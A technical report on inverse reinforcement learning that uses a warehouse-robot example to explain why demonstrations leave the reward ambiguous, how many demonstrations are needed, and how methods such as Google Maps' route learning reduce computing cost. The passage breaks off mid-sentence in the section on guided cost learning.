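# Inverse reinforcement learning: problems of safety, opacity, demonstrations and computing cost

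## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what its critics say

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from a record of what they do. Its output is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well under it. Engineers usually then train a machine by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward function that IRL recovered.

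Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) exists because people find reward functions hard to write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested motorway. A designer might award +1 whenever the car's speed gets closer to that of the traffic and −1 whenever the difference grows. This reward leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind, and every addition needs more tuning. Recordings of drivers who merge well are easier to get. Researchers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights, and to predict the routes of taxis. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the largest published application its authors know of, which estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The model had 360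 million parameters and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### The problem and its terms

Most IRL methods describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a delivery robot might move around a warehouse floor divided into square cells, some of them wet. The state is the robot's current cell, and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. The transition probabilities reflect how often the wheels slip. The rewards are negative because the robot receives a penalty for each cell it crosses.

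A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return from one run of the policy is the discounted total R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and the policy's value is its average return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Many IRL methods also assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum **w**·φ(s), where φ(s) are measurable features of the state chosen by the engineer and **w** is the list of weights. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) points out that this restricts the method less than it seems to, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state. The assumption makes policies easy to compare, because the value of a policy becomes **w**·μ(π), where μ(π) is the list of expected feature counts, or the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. The robot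 needs only two features, "this cell is dry" and "this cell is wet", so its routes can be compared by how many cells of each kind they cross.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the IRL problem its standard form. The task is to start with an MDP that lacks a reward function and behaviour assumed to be optimal, then find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. They intended it for modelling how people and animals learn and for building machines that learn a skill from an expert.

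Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to learn from an expert. It takes the expert's recorded action in each state and fits a function from states to actions. It needs no reward and little computation, but small errors can compound, as each one carries the machine further from the states in the recording. Brown's larger objection is that cloning copies the demonstrator's actions without capturing the reasons for them. A cloned warehouse robot that has learned to turn left at a certain pillar has nothing to guide it in a building without the pillar, whereas a robot that has learned the rewards for wet and dry cells can plan a new route there. On this view, a reward function is worth the extra trouble because it still applies in a new environment.

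### Why demonstrations never fix one reward

How well the learned reward transfers to new settings depends on how much of the true reward the demonstrations reveal. Suppose a worker steers the robot to the loading bay along a route of 10 dry cells instead of a shorter one with 4 dry cells and 2 wet ones. Let d be the penalty for a dry cell and w the penalty for a wet cell (a single number, unlike the bold **w**, which here is the pair −d and −w). Ignoring slipping and discounting, the worker's route has a total penalty of 10d and the other route 4d + 2w. If the worker chose well, 10d is no more than 4d + 2w, so the recording shows only that w is at least 3d.

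Now the company moves the robot to a second site, where it can either cross 5 dry cells and 1 wet one or go around through 15 dry cells. The total penalty is 5d + w for the direct route and 15d for the detour, so the detour is better only if w exceeds 10d. Wet-cell penalties of 4d and 20d both fit the demonstration, but the first favours the direct route and the second favours the detour. Repeating the demonstration would not show which penalty is right, because a worker who never errs would take the same 10 dry cells each time.

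In the wet floor example, the candidate rewards at least agree that water is bad. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing a more extreme ambiguity, which is that a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. Every policy then receives the same total reward, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. Rescaling is another source of ambiguity, because doubling both d and w leaves every comparison between routes unchanged. Brown removes both problems by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which rules out the zero reward and fixes the scale. For the robot, this means d + w = 1. The demonstration then puts w between 0.75 and 1, but the decision at the second site depends on whether w is above or below 10/11, about 0.91, so it remains unsettled.

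A further kind of ambiguity, potential shaping, survives the rescaling fix and is harder to see. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at states where the task ends, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each addition cancels part of the one before, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on the starting state, so it changes the total for every route from that state equally and doesn't affect which route is best.

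The individual rewards can change greatly, however. Suppose entering a dry cell gives a reward of −1 and entering a wet cell gives −4, ignore discounting again, and set Φ to 5 on wet cells and 0 elsewhere. Stepping from a dry cell into a wet one now gives +1, and stepping back out gives −6. The total for the whole route of 4 dry and 2 wet cells is still −12. Someone who looked only at the +1 would wrongly conclude that the robot had learned to prefer wet cells.

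Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what cannot be determined about the reward even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer can narrow the possible rewards down only to those that make the same actions optimal. Potential shaping, rescaling and moving w from 4d to 20d all leave the optimal actions unchanged. They add that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same result. This is the case at the first warehouse, where any w above 3d sends the robot along the dry route.

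The harm comes when the surroundings change. A different floor plan is enough, as the second site shows, and changed transition probabilities can be worse. Many methods store one reward per state and action, so a shaping term hidden in that reward is averaged over the states the action used to lead to. If the action now leads elsewhere, the terms no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward comes from city traffic, which may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that also depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the demonstrations may put essentially no constraint on the learned reward.

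Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward, provided the reward is the same in both and the demonstrators randomise in a particular way. Rawat and Rust describe the result as recovering the reward up to a constant. For the robot, a single recording from the second site would show whether the cost is above or below 10d.

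### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Since many rewards fit the demonstrations, an IRL method needs a way to choose among them. Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the expert's behavior scores clearly higher than every alternative. But real experts do not outperform the alternatives so clearly, because they make mistakes, hesitate, and respond to things that the features leave out. Later methods therefore model the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks the better action.

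The common choice is the Boltzmann model. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The model then sets the probability of each action to

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions b. The rationality parameter β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the model approaches a demonstrator who never errs. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

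Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, combines this model with Bayes' rule. Given demonstrations D,

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability given to each reward function before seeing the demonstrations, and P(D | R) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all the recorded actions. The result, the posterior, is a probability distribution over reward functions that keeps every reward that fits and weights each one by how well it fits. However, each candidate reward needs its own Q*, which means solving the task again.

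The wet-floor example is small enough to work out by hand. We treat the worker's decision as a single choice between two routes, keep d + w = 1, and assume at first that every value of w between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Cost of a wet cell | Before the demonstration | After it, with β = 1 | After it, with a perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3d | 75.0% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Between 3d and 10d | 15.9% | 38.9% | 63.6% |
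| Above 10d | 9.1% | 28.6% | 36.4% |

One recording has roughly tripled the probability that the robot should make the detour at the second site, from 9.1% to 28.6%. It is still possible that the worker made a mistake and that wet cells carry only a small penalty.

Mistakes also carry information. Skalse and colleagues found that a Boltzmann demonstrator with a known β leaves less of the reward undetermined than a perfect demonstrator does, because the frequency of each error shows how much reward it loses. The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on the assumed β. Say the worker makes the trip many times and takes the dry route on 80% of them. An engineer who assumes β = 1 will calculate that the penalty for a wet cell is about 12 times that for a dry one, and will send the robot on the detour. With β = 2, the same records give a ratio of about 5, and the robot drives through the water.

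Brown defends the Boltzmann model, arguing that it has predicted human actions well in experiments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less comfortable with it. They note that a full account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science, and no simple formula does that. For instance, most IRL work assumes that people are neutral towards risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. Some error in the model is unavoidable, so the important question is whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

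### Four criticisms

In a dissertation written at the University of Texas at Austin, Brown argues that IRL algorithms have limited use in the real world because they give no practical assessment of safety, often need large numbers of demonstrations, and require too much computation. These are three of the standard complaints about IRL, and Brown, who works in the field, spends most of the dissertation trying to fix them.

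The complaint about safety uses a narrower definition than the everyday one. Brown calls an algorithm safe if it "provides a measure of confidence in the correctness of the output". An algorithm can be safe in this sense and still produce a dangerous policy, as long as it also reports that the policy may be dangerous. Brown's example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching experts. The staff would first want a figure for how much worse its policy could be than the best one by the experts' own standards. If the figure is too high, the robot should request more demonstrations. A method that returned the single estimate w = 4d would send the warehouse robot through the water without indicating that the detour might be right, a possibility that the posterior in the table shows.

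Critics say demonstrations take too much of people's time. Brown wants ordinary users, not just robotics engineers, to be able to teach a machine by demonstration, but few of them will demonstrate a task hundreds of times. Many IRL methods also require a lot of computation, mainly because their inner loop solves a reinforcement learning problem, fully or partly, every time they adjust the reward. Six years later, Rawat and Rust still list this repeated solving as one of the field's two key challenges, along with the ambiguity of the reward. Their Google Maps example shows that a determined company can make substantial progress despite these challenges.

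These faults are hard to fix one at a time. Brown's first method for bounding the harm a policy could do needed few demonstrations, but it was too slow for complicated tasks. The faster methods that followed returned only one best guess at the reward, which is not enough for the safety analysis Brown wanted. Brown had to combine the two approaches to get a distribution over rewards for tasks as complex as video games.

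The fourth criticism is opacity. In *GRACE*, an Apple paper that proposes writing rewards as program code, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) object that modern IRL methods represent the reward as a deep neural network. They say such rewards are "typically opaque black boxes" that are difficult to interpret or verify. They also repeat the complaint about data and add that the rewards can be inaccurate, which matters more if nobody can read them to check.

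The criticism that IRL is opaque is surprising, because readability was one of its original selling points. Ng and Russell argued that the reward often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. Arora and Doshi likewise call the reward a succinct form of an agent's preferences. Sapora and colleagues also write that rewards are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise them, which is why they think code would suit rewards well.

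So the dispute is about how engineers write the reward down. The warehouse robot's policy needs an entry for every cell of every building, while its reward is two numbers that anyone can check. That advantage would disappear if the same preferences were spread over millions of network weights, even if the robot behaved identically. A short reward can also be unclear. The shaped reward that gives the robot points for entering a puddle would fit on a single line, but a reader could still easily misread it.

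## How many demonstrations are needed

How many of the worker's trips the warehouse company needs to record depends on what the recordings are for. A robot that only has to do as well as the worker on the same floor needs much less information than one that has to learn what the worker wants.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to copy an expert's performance without settling which reward is right. They assume a linear reward and look for a policy whose expected feature counts are close to the expert's. This works because a policy's value is **w**·μ(π), so two policies with similar counts have similar values. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, then

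|**w**·μ(π) − **w**·μ(π_E)| ≤ maxᵢ |μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E)|,

where π_E is the expert's policy and i runs over the features. (This is Brown's version, which is slightly tighter than the original.) If every count agrees to within ε, the returns agree to within ε whatever the weights are. For example, suppose the worker's trips cross 10 dry cells and 0.2 wet cells on average, while the robot's cross 10.3 and 0.1. Ignoring discounting, their average penalties differ by at most 0.3 for any d and w that add up to 1.

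The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature counts. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection and repeats. At the end, an engineer can inspect the collection and pick a policy. Alternatively, the machine can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature counts close to the expert's.

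Abbeel and Ng say that the weights their algorithm finds may not be the true ones. Their guarantee avoids the ambiguity of the reward but gives up the attraction of learning a reward, which is that it can guide behavior in new settings. At the first warehouse, the robot can match the worker's count of 10 dry cells and no wet ones. At the second site there are no recordings to match, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the robot should take the detour.

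### From feature counts to a number of recordings

The guarantee requires the expert's average counts, which an engineer has to estimate from a limited number of runs. Runs differ because the robot starts in different places and its wheels slip. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, turns this into a guarantee. If m independent measurements each lie between −1 and 1, the probability that their average is off by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−τ²m/2). If each feature lies between −1 and 1, its discounted count over a run can be as large as 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the count by 1−γ brings it into the required range. With k features, the bound on the probability that any of the averages is off by more than τ is k times as large,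 or 2k·exp(−τ²m/2). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for m gives m = (2/τ²)·ln(2k/δ).

Sampling error is only one part of the possible loss, so the analysis allows each count an error of just ε/3. Putting τ = (ε/3)(1−γ) gives the bound that Brown takes from Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*:

m ≥ 2 / ((ε/3)(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

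With 8 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the first factor is 1,800 and the logarithm is 5.77, so about 10,400 demonstrations are enough. At two minutes per trip, recording them would take the worker almost nine 40-hour weeks.

The number of demonstrations needed grows quickly as γ approaches 1 because ε is held fixed. The largest possible return is 1/(1−γ), so a loss of ε = 1 is a tenth of the maximum at γ = 0.9 and a hundredth at γ = 0.99. If ε is instead a fixed share of the largest return, γ cancels out of the formula.

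| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Demonstrations for a loss of at most 1 | Demonstrations for a loss of at most a tenth of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 41,500 | 10,400 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,040,000 | 10,400 |

Adding features has a small effect by comparison. Going from 8 features to 80 raises the requirement from 10,400 demonstrations to about 14,500, because the number of features, k, appears only inside the logarithm. In Abbeel and Ng's original formula, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ), k also appears outside it. That formula gives a slightly lower figure for 8 features, about 9,230, but for 100 features it gives 166,000, compared with 14,900 from Syed and Schapire's. Syed and Schapire believe their tighter analysis also applies to the older algorithm, which would mean the reduction comes from a better proof rather than a better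 algorithm.

Brown's version of the constant matches Syed and Schapire's only under ideal conditions. Syed and Schapire subtract several other errors from ε before dividing by 3, so each error raises the number of demonstrations needed. These errors come from solving the reinforcement learning problem inexactly, computing a policy's feature counts inexactly, cutting recordings short, and using features that cannot express the true reward. Syed and Schapire also assume that no weight is negative. An engineer who doesn't know whether the features are good or bad has to include each one twice, once with its sign reversed, and add a single feature that is always zero. For 8 features, this raises the requirement to about 11,700 demonstrations.

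Brown's dissertation also overstates how many demonstrations the formula requires. It reports that guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.9372 takes 23,146 demonstrations, but with the stated settings of γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 11,800. The formula gives Brown's number only with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, which would mean 5% confidence instead of 95%. Brown's own Value-at-Risk bound reached 0.9372 on average with one demonstration, so the comparison still favours Brown's method by a factor of thousands.

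All of these figures are worst-case guarantees. Each is a number of demonstrations that is enough for any expert on any task, including one whose runs vary as widely as the range of the features allows. Fewer may be enough for a particular task. For example, if the wheels never slip and a worker always drives the same 10 dry cells, every run is the same, so one recording gives the exact counts.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far less data than their theory called for. In one, a simulated agent moved across a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30% of moves went astray. The grid had 64 features, one for each block of cells, and the expert was a computed optimal policy. Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 14,100 demonstrations for a loss of at most a tenth of the largest return, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. Copying the expert's actions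 directly took far more.

In the other experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style recognisably. In the nasty style, the demonstrator was colliding with other cars 11.7% of the time and the learned driver 13.3%, although the share of time they spent in a given lane differed by up to 15 percentage points. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the loss could not be measured. Others have since reported using similarly few demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues used eight trajectories, while GAIL, an established imitation method, was given 2,000.

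### Recovering every reward that fits

To move the robot to another building, the company needs the reward itself, or at least the full set of rewards that fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data it takes to recover that whole set. They proved a minimax lower bound, which means that for every possible method there is some task of a given size on which it needs at least this many samples on average. Leaving out constants, the bound is

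(H³SA/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon, the number of steps in the task. If the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step, H² replaces H³. As before, δ is the probability of failure, but ε now measures an error in the reward rather than a loss of return. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Every reward that truly fits must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in any state, for any action, at any step. Every reward in the estimated set must also be this close to one that truly fits.

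For a floor of 100 cells with four possible moves, trips of 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the hardest task of this size needs roughly 700,000 samples. This figure includes the constant factors and assumes that slip probabilities don't change over time.

Each sample in this theorem is a query to a simulator, not a human demonstration. The learner names a state, an action and a step, and the simulator returns one possible next state and the expert's action in the named state. Metelli and colleagues state the main theorem for a learner that already knows the expert's whole policy. All 700,000 samples therefore go towards learning the floor's slip probabilities, and an engineer who already knew these exactly would need no samples. The proof shows why so many can be necessary. In one of its hard cases, all actions but one lead to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the remaining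 action reaches the good state slightly more often. The learner has to find that action because the expert avoids it, and a reward that fits must make avoiding it optimal.

The bound is therefore a problem for anyone without a good simulator, but it has little bearing on how much time the expert must spend. Metelli and colleagues point out that only the set of actions the expert ever takes in a state matters here, not how often the expert takes each one. They also proved that sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound.

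Their results are also relevant to whether IRL needs more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. The amount of data required grows with the number of actions and the horizon, as is typical of both. The extra factor of S resembles results on reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores an environment before being told the reward. By this measure, recovering every compatible reward takes about as much data as preparing for any possible reward.

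Metelli and colleagues show that when rewards depend only on the cell, as in this report's example, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can drastically change the set of compatible rewards. Suppose the expert takes an action that leads to one state with a probability just above a half and to another with a probability just below it, while the alternative action splits evenly between them. The expert's choice implies that the first state is at least as good as the second. If the engineer estimates the first probability at just under a half, the same choice implies that the second state is at least as good as the first. For rewards of this kind, collecting more samples doesn't guarantee that the estimated set gets steadily closer to the true one.

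A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for a robot arm, whose joints can take infinitely many positions. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, instead assume smoothness, meaning that similar states and actions have similar costs and consequences. They restrict the cost function to combinations of a fixed set of simpler functions and check the conditions for optimality at randomly chosen points, which gives guarantees for a finite number of samples. They also note that the leading methods for continuous tasks work well in experiments but have no formal guarantees, and that there is little theory on such problems.

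### Different environments instead of more recordings

Neither bound helps the company decide what to do at the second site. If the worker never errs, the probability that the detour is right is 36.4% after one trip along the 10 dry cells, and it is still 36.4% after a thousand more.

A different floor plan gives new information straight away. With d + w = 1, the first recording leaves w somewhere between 0.75 and 1. An engineer could then lay out a floor where the worker must cross either 1 wet cell or 7 extra dry ones. The worker will choose the wet cell if w is below 7d, which means below 0.875, so the choice cuts the range in half. Each further layout can halve it again, so eight layouts in total can narrow w to within a thousandth. The number of layouts needed grows with the logarithm of the precision.

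Amin and Singh proved a general result of this kind in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They distinguish ambiguity that no observation could remove, which they consider largely superficial, from ambiguity that remains because the observer has not watched the agent in the right environments. A learner who can choose the environments can remove all of the second kind, and in one setting a small number of environments is enough. A company's choice is more limited. It cannot rebuild its warehouse eight times, but it may own several with different floors, and it can at least choose which trips to record.

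*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Jiang and Singh, reports that most earlier studies took all their data from a single environment. The few that used several aimed to predict or copy behaviour in those environments, not to learn a reward that would work on a new task. In cooperative IRL, a framework from 2016, a human acts alongside the machine and can actively reduce its uncertainty about the reward, but the reward remains ambiguous as long as both stay in one environment.

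Repetition helps when the demonstrator makes mistakes at a known rate. Suppose the worker chooses the dry route on 80% of trips and β = 1 is exactly right. The best estimate of w is then 0.923, just above 0.909, where the detour becomes worthwhile. It would take about 1,900 trips at the first site to put the estimate two standard errors above that threshold, but only about 660 at the second, where the choice depends more strongly on w. Known randomness is also why Cao and colleagues needed only two environments, whereas a perfect demonstrator needs a new layout each time the uncertainty about w is halved. If the assumed β is wrong, more trips make the engineer more confident in a wrong estimate.

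### Imperfect and inexperienced demonstrators

The worst-case bounds treat the expert as fixed, but the quality of the demonstrations affects what the robot can learn. Syed and Schapire point out that feature matching guarantees that the robot will do almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly". Their alternative treats learning as a game in which an opponent picks the weights that make the robot look worst compared with the expert, and the robot picks the policy that does best against the opponent. For this method, the engineer must specify in advance whether each feature is good or bad.

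In the warehouse, crossing either kind of cell lowers the reward. Suppose the worker crosses 12 dry cells and 1 wet one when a route of 10 dry cells is available. The 10-cell route is better under any weights, so the apprentice takes it and does better than the worker.

The same method can run without any demonstrations, choosing the policy with the best worst case. For the robot, this is the short route through the water, because its total penalty can never exceed 4, while the dry route's could reach 10 if dry cells carried all the weight. A single recording of the worker taking the dry route is enough to make the method choose that route instead.

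Companies often have several mediocre demonstrators and no expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the engineer to set an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. Their method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within the limit set for them. Adding a demonstrator can then shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that the set narrows towards the right reward if some blend of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The set can also narrow this way when every demonstrator is poor overall, provided that together they cover enough of the task to rule out each wrong reward.

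They tested the second claim on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut, ignored the others and supplied 100 recordings. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the top score under the learned reward, so 0 would be perfect. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. They compared this with maximum entropy IRL, a common method that assumes behaviour becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises, and fits one reward to all the recordings together. Its shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, even with the same 2,000 recordings from 20 demonstrators, because it averages out the variety in the data.

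The method's weakness is that it can throw out the true reward if the engineer sets the declared limit too low, and in practice nobody may know how far a given worker is from the best possible performance. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Ranking the recordings, which the report covers later, requires less from the engineer.

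Producing usable demonstrations takes effort for ordinary users. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, cite earlier research in which unfamiliar remote controls made everyday tasks take four to seven times as long. They asked 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a program to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations, while the other half could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned these instructions into the structure of a driving program, and the demonstrations set its numerical values. Both versions learn policies directly without recovering a reward, so the study is evidence about the effort of teaching, not about IRL itself.

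The two groups' programs drove about equally fast on the practice track, but the group with instructions used an average of 5,455 "demonstrations", while the other group used 9,699. These are almost certainly single time steps, since nobody could drive thousands of laps in half an hour. At the game's 25 steps a second, they amount to about 3.5 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The instructed group's programs were also faster on unfamiliar tracks and handled disturbances better.

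The instructions cut the amount of driving nearly in half but did not make the teaching quicker. Sessions averaged 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Driving took up only a small part of each session. Participants also had to test what the program had learned, work out what was missing and decide when to stop, and some gave their demonstrations in pieces because they couldn't reliably finish a lap.

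## Computing a reward without solving the task again and again

To turn the company's recordings into a reward, classical IRL starts with a guess, finds the best policy under it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. Finding the best policy, the inner loop, takes most of the computation. Bayesian IRL often runs this loop for thousands of candidate rewards.

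### What the inner loop costs

When the transition probabilities are known, the standard way to solve the task is value iteration. It gives every state a provisional value, then sweeps through the states repeatedly. Each sweep replaces a state's value with the highest total any action offers, counting the reward plus the discounted average value of the states that might follow. On a grid of 81 cells with four moves, each sweep multiplies 81 probabilities by 81 values for every cell and move, which takes 81 × 4 × 81, or about 26,000, multiplications. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so at γ = 0.9, 88 sweeps are enough to cut the error to a ten-thousandth of its starting size.

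One solution therefore takes about 2.3 million multiplications. Bayesian IRL usually explores the posterior by a random walk. At each step, it changes the weights slightly, solves the task, checks how probable the demonstrations are under the new reward, and keeps or rejects the change. With 10,000 steps, this takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. A processor that does ten billion a second would finish in just over two seconds.

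A floor of 10,000 cells has 123 times as many states but needs about 15,000 times as much computation, because the number of multiplications in a sweep grows with the square of the number of states. Computing the same posterior now takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, or nearly ten hours.

Most of that work is unnecessary. A robot that tries to move one cell can only end up in one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, so all but five of the 10,000 probabilities for each move are zero. Skipping the zeros cuts the time from ten hours to about 18 seconds. A warm start, which begins each solution from the values found for the previous reward, reduces the work further. If those values have a hundredth of the usual starting error, 44 sweeps are enough instead of 88.

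For a warehouse floor, then, the inner loop takes a manageable amount of computation. It becomes a serious obstacle when the state has many parts. A robot arm with seven joints, each in one of 20 positions, has 1.28 billion states. The number of sweeps also rises as γ approaches 1, reaching 917 at γ = 0.99. Often nobody knows the transition probabilities, so the learner has to estimate them by trying actions in a simulator.

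### Making each solution cheaper

Google kept the inner loop and made it faster. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) treat each of 200 million road segments as a state and each turn as an action. They have two advantages over most users of IRL: the map already shows where every turn leads, and a turn always leads to the same place.

Barnes and colleagues started with maximum entropy IRL, which for route planning has to account for every possible path to the destination. The usual calculation spreads outward from the destination one segment at a time, so it needs many steps to reach distant roads. They instead initialized it with the value of the single best path, which an ordinary route planner finds with little computation. This warm start made training 16% faster.

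Barnes and colleagues achieved a larger speedup by considering all paths only for the next few segments and assuming that the driver takes the single best path after that. With a limit of ten segments, training ran 70% faster than with ordinary maximum entropy IRL and produced slightly better routes. They suggest that people may plan this way, comparing nearby options and approximating the rest. The researchers also merged segments that have only one exit and split the busiest junctions, which together made training 2.7 times faster. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each.

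Training the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years, although Google spread the work over many. The share of car trips for which the system predicted the driver's exact route rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, which is the 16% relative improvement that Google reports. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters and comes from only nine test cities. Both improvements are measured against a baseline that uses journey times plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

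The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less than the choice of reward. In the test cities, the new algorithm matched 50.30% of car routes and the next-best IRL method matched 50.07%. Barnes and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but they use a threshold of 0.122 rather than the usual 0.05. Replacing a simple linear reward with their largest model, under the same algorithm, raised the match rate from 45.5% to 50.3%.

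That larger model transfers less well. It includes a separate adjustment for each road segment, which can't help with a road that is missing from the data. The regional rewards also did worse in tests outside their own regions. Still, learning a reward had a practical advantage over learning a policy, because Google can calculate the reward of every segment once, store it, and use a fast route planner for each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

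### Starting the learner where the expert went

Few robots have a complete model of what their actions do. When the learner has to find out by trial and error, the inner loop can take far longer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case the number of interactions grows like Aᵀ, where A is the number of actions and T the number of steps. With four actions and 20 steps, that is about 1.1 trillion interactions.

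A task is hard to solve by trial and error when it branches at every step and only one path ends in a high reward. The learner cannot tell which branch is right until it has tried them. Yet the demonstrations already show the right path, because the expert took it. Swamy and colleagues call the classical approach counter-intuitive because it turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into a harder problem that must be solved repeatedly.

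Their remedy is to start the learner from states that the expert visited. One version works backwards, first putting the simulated robot where the worker was one step before the end and learning the last move. Then it goes back another step and learns the move before that, keeping the later moves fixed. For each step, the number of interactions grows as T³A², which is 128,000 in the example, not counting the factors for precision and confidence.

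A robot that trains only on the expert's states gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the worst case, its loss grows with the square of the number of steps, while the loss in classical IRL grows linearly. With an average error of 0.01 per step over 20 steps, the bounds on the loss are 4 and 0.2, respectively. Swamy and colleagues therefore tried starting only some training runs from the expert's states. On simulated walking tasks, doing so half the time worked better than doing so every time. In mazes, where finding the way is the main difficulty, starting from the expert's states every time worked best. Their methods found good policies faster than standard IRL on four of five tasks.

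All this requires a simulator that can be put into any chosen state, which *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues is impractical for many real robots. According to the paper, the learner wastes so much time because it has to visit states away from the expert's path to find out that their reward is low. The paper instead proposes making the learner's estimates of future return pessimistic, so that the learner stays close to what the expert did.

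*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) offers a simpler alternative. It adds the expert's recorded steps to the learner's stored experience and uses the expert's next action to estimate how good each recorded state is. This sped up learning on a standard set of simulated robot tasks without having to move the robot to a chosen state.

### Changing the reward before the policy is finished

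The methods described so far finish solving the task, or try to, before they change the reward. A computer can save time by alternating between improving the policy a little and adjusting the reward.

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, does this for maximum entropy IRL. The model gives a trip τ with total reward R(τ) the probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trip. Finding the reward that best explains the demonstrations requires Z, but there may be trillions of trips to add up. Guided cost learning estimates the sum from M trips sampled from its current policy:

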